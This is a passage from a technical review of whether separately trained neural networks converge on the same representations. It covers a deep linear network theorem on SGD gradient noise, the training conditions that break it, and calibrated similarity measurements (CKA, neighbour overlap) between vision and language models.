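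These results make convergence plausible for small linear networks, but they are not a general proof, and Ziyin is an author of all of them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports that most rigorous work on the long-run behaviour of SGD still relies on continuous-time approximations. Recent exact results that keep the full structure of the noise show broken ergodicity in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, meaning that training can fail to explore all the states available to it. SGD may therefore not reach the same kernel from every starting point.

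### Symmetry, capacity and simplicity

Ziyin and colleagues say that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. Their setting has only one task, all the networks have enough capacity, and all the solutions compute the same function. They attribute the universal representation to "symmetry alone".

Once every layer is as wide as the rank of V, the agreement is exact, so more width or depth can't improve it. Networks can also agree perfectly when they are too narrow to compute the true map. In the example, two networks with a single hidden unit each do best by keeping the first coordinate and discarding the second. Their loss is 3 instead of 2, but their kernels match perfectly. A formula that Ziyin and colleagues derive for narrow networks gives an alignment of 0.97 between one of these networks and a wider one, so two equally limited networks can agree more closely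 than two networks of unequal capability.

The "symmetry alone" explanation is less convincing. The symmetry between adjacent layers gives the loss infinitely many minima with different kernels, and the finite steps and sampling noise then determine which of them training reaches. In the talk, Ziyin more accurately names both symmetry and entropy as the cause.

Whether simplicity plays a part depends on what has to be simple. If the function has to be simple, then all the global minima are equally simple, as Ziyin and colleagues say. But Huh and colleagues introduced simplicity to distinguish between models that agree on the data and differ inside, and the extra term distinguishes between them too. Ziyin and Chuang describe this term as encouraging both the representation and the gradient to be simple, meaning that they have a small norm.

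It also closely resembles the smallest-activation criterion of Braun and colleagues, which gives a kernel that doesn't depend on the raw inputs. When the noise is equally strong in every label, S for a two-layer network is a weighted sum of the two quantities in that criterion, the squared hidden activations and the squared second-layer weights. The weighting affects only the scale of the kernel. So the theorem can be read as a precise version of the simplicity argument, in which SGD is biased toward small activations rather than small first-layer weights. This bias lets networks with different kinds of input learn the same representation.

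The theorem partly supplies the proof that the simplicity argument lacked. It identifies a quantity that could select among equivalent solutions and shows that only one kernel minimises it. But it requires the two networks to have the same labels, with the same noise, and it doesn't show that the bias towards minimising this quantity is stronger in larger networks.

Ziyin and colleagues suggest treating perfect alignment as the default and looking for reasons why real networks depart from it. This approach is useful for deep linear networks, where one can list the departures. Applying it to other networks means assuming that the same mechanism dominates there, which only experiments can show.

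### Experiments on trained networks

Several of their experiments test the mechanism without comparing representations. They trained small linear and ReLU networks with SGD on noisy labels generated by another network. The difference in gradient noise between neighbouring layers fell towards zero during training, and so did the difference between the incoming and outgoing weights of individual neurons. In the two-layer ReLU network, balance improved as S fell but had no clear relation to the loss.

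They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 passes through the data. The gradients grew after the cut. This fits a penalty on large gradients that is proportional to the learning rate, and would be odd if training only lowered the loss.

The main test of alignment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ziyin and colleagues separately trained two six-layer networks with 128 neurons in each hidden layer. One network received the images, and the other the images multiplied by a random matrix. They measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between two kernels, as in CKA but without centring. They report that the representations became perfectly aligned for every pair of layers, within and between networks. This happened in linear networks and in networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinear function that keeps each activation between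 −1 and 1. The layers were much less aligned with the raw images.

The theorem doesn't explain this striking result, because Ziyin and colleagues trained these networks with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, rather than plain SGD. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a separate correction for Adam because the earlier gradient-penalty results didn't cover it. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that with unequal step sizes, the extra term generally also depends on rotations of the weights, which removes a symmetry that the proof uses.

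The digits also don't meet the proof's requirement that errors be independent of the input, because a linear network can't classify them perfectly and its errors depend on the image. Ziyin and Chuang say that when the errors depend on the input, the global minimum is not perfectly aligned. If alignment on MNIST was perfect, something other than the theorem must have contributed. The score may also have overstated the agreement. Without centring, a large average vector common to all the images pushes the cosine towards 1, however much the individual images differ.

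In a smaller experiment closer to the theorem's setting, pairs of two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons learned to imitate a fixed ReLU network on random Gaussian inputs, again with one network's inputs transformed. Some pairs were trained with SGD and others with Adam. Alignment did not depend on the batch size. The theory predicts this because changing the batch size multiplies S by the same factor at every global minimum. In the ReLU pairs trained with SGD, alignment increased as S fell and was less closely related to the loss than to S. Strong weight decay destroyed the alignment. These results support a link between gradient noise and alignment, although the linear networks also made errors that depended on the input, because they could not reproduce a ReLU network exactly.

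For large networks, Ziyin and colleagues compared vision transformers that had been trained on ImageNet. These models divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers. One comparison paired an 86-million-parameter model with a larger one, and another paired models with 304 million and 633 million parameters. CKA on 300 images was clearly positive between most layers, within and between models. It was slightly higher within a model than between models, and higher in the later layers than in the first.

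This is consistent with a weak tendency towards shared representations, but it isn't evidence for the particular mechanism. Networks with similar architectures, trained on the same photographs, would probably learn similar representations under any of the explanations Huh and colleagues proposed. The theorem also predicts that all the hidden layers of a network have the same kernel, but in the transformers alignment varied from layer to layer.

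## Conditions that break the deep linear result

Perfect alignment between deep linear networks depends on details of the data and the training. Ziyin and Chuang describe six changes that break it and add a seventh in a footnote. Each change lets the kernel depend on something that can differ between two networks, such as their inputs, starting weights or learning rates.

To show how much each change matters, the examples again use the true map V = diag(4, 1), with two trainable layers and no fixed matrices. The underlying input x and the label noise have identity covariance unless stated otherwise. In this baseline case, the theorem gives every hidden layer a kernel proportional to diag(4, 1).

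### Weight decay

Weight decay adds γ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Ziyin and Chuang isolate its effect by combining a very small γ with gradient flow, which has no penalty on gradient noise. Training then selects the global minimum with the smallest ‖θ‖².

Suppose network A receives x and network B receives x with its second coordinate multiplied by 4. Each network must satisfy W₂W₁Z = V, where Z is its input transform, so W₂W₁ must equal VZ⁻¹. The sum of squared weights is smallest when the two layers contribute equally to this product.

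| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input transform Z | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 4) |
| Product W₂W₁ | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 0.25) |
| W₁ and W₂, each | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 0.5) |
| Hidden representation | (2x₁, x₂) | (2x₁, 2x₂) |
| Hidden kernel | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 4) |

For inputs with identity covariance, the CKA between the two kernels is

$$\frac{4\cdot4+1\cdot4}{\sqrt{4^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+4^2}}\approx0.86.$$

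If B's second coordinate were multiplied by 100 instead of 4, the CKA would be 0.28. The penalty on gradient noise alone would make B's first layer undo the whole input transform, but weight decay makes the layers share the correction, so part of the transform remains in the hidden representation.

With D layers, and with V and Z positive and diagonal as here, Ziyin and Chuang find that the i-th hidden representation is

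$$h^{(i)}=V^{i/D}\,Z^{(D-i)/D}\,x.$$

Early layers therefore retain most of the input transform. In four-layer versions of A and B, the CKA between corresponding layers is 0.65 in the first hidden layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.99 in the third. Different layers of one network no longer match exactly either, and the first and third hidden layers of network A have a CKA of 0.94.

Weight decay breaks agreement between networks that receive different kinds of input. Braun and colleagues proved that the smallest-weight solutions of a two-layer network all share a kernel, so repeated runs of one such network still agree under weight decay.

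### How weight decay and gradient noise trade off

Ordinary training has both gradient noise and weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the balance condition then becomes

$$\eta\,(G_{i+1}-G_i)=4\gamma\,\big(W_{i+1}^{\top}W_{i+1}-W_iW_i^{\top}\big),$$

where η is the learning rate and the G's describe the gradient noise on either side of a hidden layer. Without weight decay, the gradient noise balances. Without gradient noise, the weights balance. Ziyin and colleagues say that real networks are somewhere in between, because the two usually can't balance at once.

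In the example, we can calculate where. If η and γ are both small, the outcome depends only on r = 4γB/η, where B is the batch size. Network A's kernel is proportional to diag(4, 1) for any r. Network B's is proportional to diag(k, 1), with

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{128+r}{8+r}}.$$

| r | k for network B | CKA with network A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weight decay) | 4.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.79 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 2.77 | 0.995 |
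| 100 | 1.45 | 0.94 |
| no gradient noise | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A little weight decay does almost no harm here. But the ratio r grows as the learning rate falls, so the tenfold cut that practitioners often make late in training can move network B from one row to the next. This is also a weakness in the theorem, which sets γ to zero and then lets η approach zero. If γ is instead fixed at any positive value, however small, r becomes infinite in that limit and weight decay determines the kernel.

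Ziyin and colleagues found that strong weight decay destroyed the alignment between their pairs of small networks, with both Adam and SGD, and considered this a verification of their theorem. The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the theorem concerns very small weight decay, which leaves the network at a global minimum of the loss. Large weight decay also makes a network lose whatever it has learned only weakly. In network A without gradient noise, each diagonal entry of W₂W₁ falls by γ, so a γ of 1 or more removes the second coordinate. This effect could have contributed to the loss of alignment in the experiment.

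Batch size made no difference to alignment in these experiments. With moderate weight decay, however, the theory predicts that larger batches reduce alignment, because r is proportional to the batch size B.

### Gradient flow remembers where it started

Gradient flow without weight decay has no preference among the global minima, so the starting weights decide which one it reaches. To see why, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W_{i+1}W_i. The chain rule gives the motion of the two matrices:

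$$\dot W_{i+1}=-G\,W_i^{\top},\qquad \dot W_i=-W_{i+1}^{\top}G.$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_{i+1}^{\top}W_{i+1}\big)=-\big(W_iG^{\top}W_{i+1}+W_{i+1}^{\top}GW_i^{\top}\big)=\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_iW_i^{\top}\big).$$

The difference C = W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ therefore never changes. Whatever imbalance the two layers start with, they still have at the end.

Suppose two networks both receive x. All the weight matrices start diagonal, with every diagonal entry at 0.1, except that the second entry of W₁ is 2 in the second network. The matrices stay diagonal, so each coordinate evolves separately. The first network has C = 0 and ends with the kernel diag(4, 1). In the second network, the second entry of C is 0.1² − 2² = −3.99. Training preserves this difference between the squares of the coordinate's two weights, and their product must end at 1, so the final kernel is diag(4, 4.23).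 Both networks compute V exactly, but their CKA is 0.84, and further training would not change it.

If all the weights start close to zero, C is also close to zero, and gradient flow ends near the smallest-weight solution. Weight decay also removes the influence of the initial weights, because C then shrinks in proportion to e^{−4γt}.

Ziyin and colleagues propose the general hypothesis that "irreversibility enables universal representation learning". They reason that a solution isn't universal if it retains information about its starting weights, and that irreversible training erases this information. Erasing it is necessary for universal agreement, but the weight decay example shows that it isn't enough. Networks A and B would each reach the same kernel from almost any starting weights, but A's kernel differs from B's.

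### The units of the labels

An invertible transform of the inputs leaves the theorem intact, but a transform of the labels does not. Suppose that both networks receive x, and that network B's second label uses a unit half as large, so that all its values double. For B, the true map becomes diag(4, 2) and the noise variances become 1 and 4. The theorem's formula multiplies the true map by the standard deviations of the noise, giving

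$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}.$$

B's kernel is then proportional to diag(4, 4), and its CKA with network A is again 0.86. Changing the second label from metres to centimetres would lower the CKA to 0.24. The labels carry the same information in either unit, but the network learns a different representation because squared error gives more importance to labels with larger values. Rotating the labels would not lower the CKA, since it doesn't change their relative importance.

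Ziyin and Chuang call this failure surprising and note that no experiment has confirmed it. They ask whether some other algorithm could find representations that are invariant to the labels as well as to the inputs. A first layer that whitened its input would produce such representations, but its kernel would depend only on input statistics and so would contain no information about the task.

The condition on labels is a serious obstacle to applying the theorem to the Platonic hypothesis. An image classifier and a language model predict different things, so their labels differ by more than a change of units. Like Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, the deep linear theorem is about solutions to a single task.

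### Unfinished training and private features

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still decreases in some directions. A deep linear network at such a point has learned only part of the true map. If training starts from small equal weights, the weights for each coordinate at first grow at a rate proportional to its entry in V, so those for the first coordinate grow four times as fast as those for the second. The network can therefore spend a long time near the saddle where it has learned only the first coordinate.

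If training stops at the saddle where the network has learned only the first coordinate, the kernel is proportional to diag(1, 0), and its CKA with a finished network is 0.97. A network at the other saddle, with only the second coordinate, would have a CKA of 0.24 with the finished network and zero with the network at the first saddle. These alignments are no longer perfect, though Ziyin and Chuang point out that they are never negative.

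Two networks can also learn different representations because each receives a feature that the other doesn't. Suppose network A receives a shared feature s and a private feature a, while network B receives s and a different private feature b. All three features are independent with variance one. Both networks are trained to predict the same three labels, which are noisy copies of s, a and b. Each can predict only two of them, so A's hidden layer represents s and a, and B's represents s and b. Their CKA is 0.5. If the labels depended only on s, both hidden layers would represent only s and would align perfectly.

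### When the solution is too sharp to reach

Gradient descent can settle only where the loss isn't too sharply curved. On the loss λθ²/2, each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight θ by 1 − ηλ, so θ diverges if the curvature λ is greater than 2/η. Training often moves towards more sharply curved regions until the curvature reaches about this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. If the curvature at the perfectly aligned solution is above the limit, SGD can't stay there.

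Two networks that differ only in their learning rates could end with different kernels. Suppose V is the identity and the noise variance is 1 in the first label and 0.0001 in the second. With half the squared error as the loss, the solution that minimises gradient noise has a maximum curvature of about 72, so SGD can settle there only if the learning rate is below about 0.028. The flattest global minimum has a maximum curvature of 2 and allows any rate below 1. The kernel is proportional to diag(1, 0.01) at the solution that minimises gradient noise and to diag(1, 1) at the flattest minimum.

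Ziyin and Chuang attribute such sharp solutions to extreme input transforms. A later paper by Xu and colleagues, which shares two authors with theirs, suggests putting more emphasis on uneven label noise. When all labels are equally noisy, minimising gradient noise selects the flattest global minimum, as measured by total curvature. An extreme input transform can make this minimum sharp, but the other global minima are then at least as sharp. Uneven label noise creates flatter solutions with different kernels.

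Ziyin and colleagues varied the learning rate and the noise balance in two-layer linear networks. Training reached the edge of stability at the point their formula predicted. In one sharpening run, the gradient noise fell, then rose late in training, when the loss surface had become steep. Their first-order theory can't explain the rise, which they attribute to higher-order effects of the step size.

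### Errors that depend on the input

The proof requires the errors to be independent of the input. If they aren't, inputs with large errors count more in the balance condition. Ziyin and Chuang say in a footnote that this rules out perfect alignment.

The same derivation shows that the kernels still agree if the input affects only the overall size of the noise, and not how the noise is divided among the labels. They can differ if the input affects which labels are noisy. For example, let the inputs be Gaussian and let the noise in label i have variance xᵢ², so that a label is noisier when the matching coordinate is large in magnitude. Network A's kernel is still proportional to diag(4, 1), but network B, whose second input coordinate is four times larger, has a kernel proportional to diag(2.49, 1). Their CKA is 0.99, so the kernels differ only slightly in this case.

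Softmax models have errors of this kind even when their probabilities are exactly right. A language model's error is the difference between its probabilities and the word that follows. After some contexts one word is almost certain, while after others several particular words are plausible. The input therefore determines both the size of the error and which words it involves.

### Which conditions hold for large models

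Most of these conditions are common when training large models. Developers routinely use weight decay, train different models on different data with different objectives, and stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Exact gradient flow never occurs, because real training takes finite steps. Whether large models reach the edge of stability depends on the optimiser and its settings. Ziyin and colleagues expect uneven label noise to be common in language, since words like "the" are easier to predict than nouns with many synonyms.

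Many developers use AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. To cover unequal step sizes, Ziyin and colleagues replace the learning rate with a fixed matrix Λ, so that the extra term becomes

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\,\|\sqrt{\Lambda}\,\nabla\ell\|^2.$$

Ziyin and colleagues regard Adam as an algorithm of this type, although its step sizes change during training. They prove perfect alignment only for a single learning rate. AdamW's weight decay may not favour the smallest-weight solution either. A 2024 paper by Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li, which Ziyin and colleagues cite, describes AdamW as optimising under a limit on the largest weight. Rotating the hidden layer can change the largest weight, so the argument that orientation doesn't matter no longer applies. For instance, rotating W₁ = diag(2, 1) by 45 degrees lowers its largest entry from 2 to 1.41.

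There is some direct evidence that weight decay affects the representations of language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models pretrained with different amounts of it. Linear classifiers predicted sentiment and topic more accurately from the representations of models trained with stronger weight decay. The classifiers were applied to each model separately, so this result doesn't show whether stronger weight decay makes two models more or less alike.

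The proof relies on an exchange between layers that most nonlinear layers don't allow. Ziyin and Chuang suggest treating the earlier layers as approximately linear for inputs close to a common average, and cite evidence that the last layers of well-trained networks behave almost linearly. Even so, Ziyin and colleagues call their restriction to exact symmetries a major limitation. Xu and colleagues found that uneven label noise makes nonlinear networks, including transformers, converge to sharper solutions. This supports the idea that gradient noise influences nonlinear training, but sharpness is not a measure of alignment.

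Yamins and Nayebi independently extend their matching results to residual networks and transformers with certain nonlinear layers. These results don't depend on SGD noise, so weight decay doesn't directly undermine them. However, they apply only to networks without redundant units and don't guarantee equal kernels.

### Is perfect alignment the default?

Researchers usually expect separately trained networks to have unrelated representations, and try to explain any resemblance. Ziyin and colleagues propose starting from perfect alignment and explaining any departure from it, much as a physicist might start with frictionless motion.

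This approach gives specific predictions to test, which the usual starting assumption that networks are unrelated does not. If weight decay is an important cause of disagreement between networks with different inputs, reducing it should make their representations agree more, especially in early layers. Changing the units of the labels should change the representation. Ziyin and Chuang also predict that alignment will always appear together with a change in sharpness.

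The comparison with friction is less persuasive when the departures from the theorem are large. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA of real models at about 0.2, so these models would lack most of the similarity that the comparison treats as the default. In the linear examples, an ordinary change of units lowers CKA from 1 to 0.24. Weight decay isn't always a small correction either, since it can determine the kernel completely when the learning rate is low enough. Because the result fails under common training settings, it can't be used to predict how similar large models will be.

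The size of a departure also depends on the test inputs. Networks A and B in the weight decay example have a CKA of 0.86 when both coordinates of x vary equally, but 0.997 when the second has a tenth of the variance of the first. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues more generally that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because representations also depend on the data used to compare them.

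The theorem justifies treating alignment as the default for deep linear networks that share their labels and use no weight decay. To extend that default to large models, researchers would need to show that alignment rises towards 1 as the known causes of disagreement are removed. Experiments on small networks have begun to test this, but no comparable test on large models is known.

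## Similarity measured in trained networks

Since 2024, researchers have compared many trained vision and language models. Most find that the models resemble each other more than they would by chance, and that some similarity scores rise as the models become more capable. The researchers disagree about what the models share and how much of the rise comes from the measurement method. The scores for image and text models remain far from the exact agreement that the theorems describe.

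### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved. A model solved a task if it reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks overlapped more with each other than models that solved few did.

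These models differed in architecture and training data as well as competence. Forty-nine were small ResNet-18 networks, most of them trained on different collections of real or synthetic images. Seventeen were transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP. If the transformers were also the most competent, part of the trend could come from their similar architecture and training data.

To compare images with text, Huh and colleagues used vision transformers and three families of language models: BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Each vision model received 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and each language model received their captions. They represented a caption at a given layer by averaging the vectors of all its tokens. They then computed the overlap for every pair of vision and language layers and kept the highest value.

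The overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text, and it was also higher for more capable vision models. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, overlapped with language models more than the other vision models did, but this overlap fell after CLIP was further trained to classify photographs. Language models with representations more similar to DINOv2's also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

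The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours. That is about 16 times chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

The 0.16 is a neighbour overlap and can't be compared with a CKA score. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests, the same two models scored much higher on CKA than on neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues' formula divides the number of shared neighbours by ten, so 1.6 shared neighbours give 0.16. One table in the 2024 paper describes the overlap as "intersection over union", which would give 0.09.

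The choice of score also affects the trend. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same modality. When they varied the number of neighbours in a related score, the upward trend was clearest with small numbers.

### Calibrating scores against shuffled data

Two unrelated representations can have a high similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the data. They compute the score on the correct image–caption pairs, then repeat the computation several hundred times, each time randomly reassigning the captions to images. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' representations without changing either one, so the shuffled scores show how much similarity arises by chance.

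Let c be the value that 95% of all these scores, including the real one, don't exceed. The calibrated version of a score s with a maximum of 1 is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below c becomes 0. For example, with c = 0.20, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.375.

Chance similarity matters most for CKA, because it grows with the width of the representation. In a wide random representation, any two inputs are almost at right angles. Its kernel therefore has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small entries elsewhere. Two such kernels look alike even if their small entries are unrelated. According to a formula from Shi and colleagues, the average chance CKA is about d/(n + d) for n inputs and d independent coordinates of equal variance. The table shows values for 1,024 inputs.

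| Width d | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because two random sets of ten inputs, drawn from the other 1,023, share 10/1,023 of their members on average, whatever the width.

Width also inflates CKA when two models' representations are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that for any fixed true CKA between 0 and 1, the CKA measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the representations get wider.

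*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that random matrices may be a poor guide to trained networks because trained networks' representations are highly structured. It finds that the angles between raw representations do not get closer to 90 degrees as the representations get wider. But Gröger and colleagues also measured the chance level, c, in trained vision transformers. With the number of images fixed, c rose with the total width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. The effect therefore also occurs in trained networks, although their coordinates vary unequally and the table overstates its size.

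Depth also inflates scores when the score is the maximum over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to every layer and taking the maximum score, as they do for the real data.

### What survives calibration

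Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–text comparison on 204 pairs of models. They computed each score's correlation with the language model's performance, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
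| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset in which DINOv2 is the only vision family. Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal entries, so its chance level is zero.

Calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity, which is measured using all the distances, increases with capability, but it hardly affected neighbour overlap. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both kinds of score.

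Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on how far away the neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that considers only very close inputs and depends on their exact distances. After calibration, this score was indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models. The results were similar overall on 1,024 video clips with text, although small video models had low neighbour overlap however large the language model was.

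They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same kernel have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't always true.

Their account of the earlier evidence overstates what Huh and colleagues found with global scores. They write that Huh and colleagues reported convergence under global as well as local scores, and they list Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) among other reports of global convergence. But Huh and colleagues called their own trend in CKA, a global score, very weak and based their case on neighbours, where the evidence still holds after calibration.

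### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the loss of the CKA trend may itself be an artefact. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. When the score is a maximum over layers, c tends to follow the combination of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the one with the highest real score.

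Suppose a small model's best layer has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model, and the chance level is 0.20 in all its layers. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25. A larger model's best layer has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.20, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum over layers uses the higher chance level and gives (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.17, so the larger model appears less similar to the vision model than the small one does. Calibrating the best layer alone gives (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.375, so the larger model appears more similar.

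Shi and colleagues found that, in the LLaMA family, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. They could predict the drop from the features of each model alone. Calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend when they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the features as Huh and colleagues did.

This makes the calibrated maximum a poor measure of how similarity changes with size, though it doesn't invalidate the calibration as a test of whether two models are more similar than chance. The row for unbiased CKA remains puzzling. By another formula from Shi and colleagues, the shuffled scores for 1,024 inputs at one combination of layers should average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Subtracting such a small chance level should barely affect the trend, yet the trend vanished. Neither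 width nor the choice of layers easily explains this, so it is still uncertain whether global similarity grows with capability.

### Tightening the required agreement

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap depends only on nearby inputs, and it records which inputs are close but not how close they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these differences. They wanted a score that ignores distances, as neighbour overlap does, but reflects the layout of the whole dataset.

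Another measure of similarity is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 4.5 on a line, it links 0 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 4.5. After calibration, the score rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the same 204 pairs.

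You and colleagues then made both scores depend on distance. They divided each model's distances by a typical large distance, and gave every shared neighbour or link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. The last two columns below give the average score as a share of the score without weights.

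| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller τ lowers every weight unless the lengths match exactly, so the scores had to fall. You et al. therefore put more emphasis on the trend with model size, which flattened as τ fell. They found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and text models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

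The flattening at small values of τ is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation could hide a modest trend. For a pair of models with an overlap of 0.16, about 1,600 of the 10,240 neighbour relations match. If 5.8% of the score remains, it is equivalent to fewer than 100 fully weighted relations.

The claim about global structure has a more serious problem, because the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, two of the three links do this, and only the link from 1 to 3 joins separate groups. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models share are nearest-neighbour links. This overlap between the two scores would help to explain their correlation of 0.968. There were more of the other shared links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues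 could not establish that the number of these links grows with model size.

How local a nearest-neighbour comparison is depends on the size of the test set. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 images but the closest 0.001% of a million. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapses on larger sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the finer comparison. In their tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

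### Ordering the criteria by strength

These disputes are partly about which kind of agreement counts as convergence. Shi and colleagues rank the criteria by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The table lists the criteria from strongest to weakest and adds the results that predict each kind of agreement.

| What two models agree on | Score that equals 1 when they do | Where theory predicts it |
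|---|---|---|
| All distances | none that ignores scale | Idealised contrastive learners; JEPAs with a unique optimum |
| All distances, up to one scale factor | CKA | Deep linear networks that minimise gradient noise |
| The order of all distances | Rank correlation of the distances | Contrastive learners with different losses |
| The k nearest neighbours of each input | Neighbour overlap | Any of the cases above |

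The order of all distances also determines the minimum spanning tree, but two models can have the same tree and different sets of neighbours, or vice versa.

Huh and colleagues' theory thus predicts agreement at the top of the table, while most of their evidence concerns the bottom row.

The table has no row for equality up to a linear map, which the softmax theorem predicts. A linear map can change the nearest neighbours by stretching some directions more than others, so the theorem doesn't guarantee even the property in the bottom row. Shi and colleagues calculate that an input is sure to keep its ten nearest neighbours if the stretch changes the ratio of any two squared distances by a factor smaller than the ratio of the squared distances to its eleventh and tenth neighbours. That ratio is typically only a few per cent above one. Two language models that satisfy the softmax theorem exactly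 could therefore have low neighbour overlap as well as low CKA. None of the scores in the table tests the theorem, because none involves fitting a linear map.

### How neighbours can agree when distances don't

A difference in training objectives can produce the Aristotelian pattern. Shi and colleagues prove this for a finite world in which two contrastive learners see the same positive pairs. One uses InfoNCE, and the other uses the spectral contrastive loss, which penalises squared inner products instead of taking logarithms. With unlimited data, and under a balance condition on how often inputs occur, both learn the same relation between inputs. But if D is the squared distance between two inputs in the first model, their squared distance in the second is

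$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where t is the temperature. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so every neighbour stays a neighbour, but the largest is now about twice the smallest instead of four times. Neighbour overlap reaches 1 in the limit, while CKA approaches a value below 1. More data can't close that gap.

This result limits the idealised contrastive argument, because two learners trained with different contrastive losses can have different kernels even with the same data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation.

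*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* locates the shared part in the attributes of objects. It models the representation of an object X as

$$f(X)=\sum_{i}m_i\,a_i+\text{noise},$$

where the sum runs over the few attributes that X has. The vector aᵢ stands for an attribute and the number mᵢ for its importance. Models share the list of attributes that each object has, but each model has its own attribute vectors, weights and noise.

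Suppose a model represents each object as a weighted sum of perpendicular attribute vectors, scaled to length one. A cat has the attributes "animal", "furry" and "purring", a dog has "animal", "furry" and "barking", and a truck shares no attributes with either. If one model weights each object's three attributes equally, the inner product of cat and dog is 0.67. If another gives weights of 0.4 each to "animal" and "furry" and 0.82 to "purring" or "barking", the inner product is 0.32. The inner product of cat and truck is zero in both models. Both models therefore place the cat closer to the dog than to the truck, but the distance between cat and dog differs.

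The paper proves a version of this for nearly perpendicular attribute vectors. If interference and noise are small, the number of attributes two objects share roughly determines whether they are neighbours, though the weights can still change the distances. The proof assumes that all models encode the same attributes, so it explains why they agree about neighbours only if something else explains why they share those attributes.

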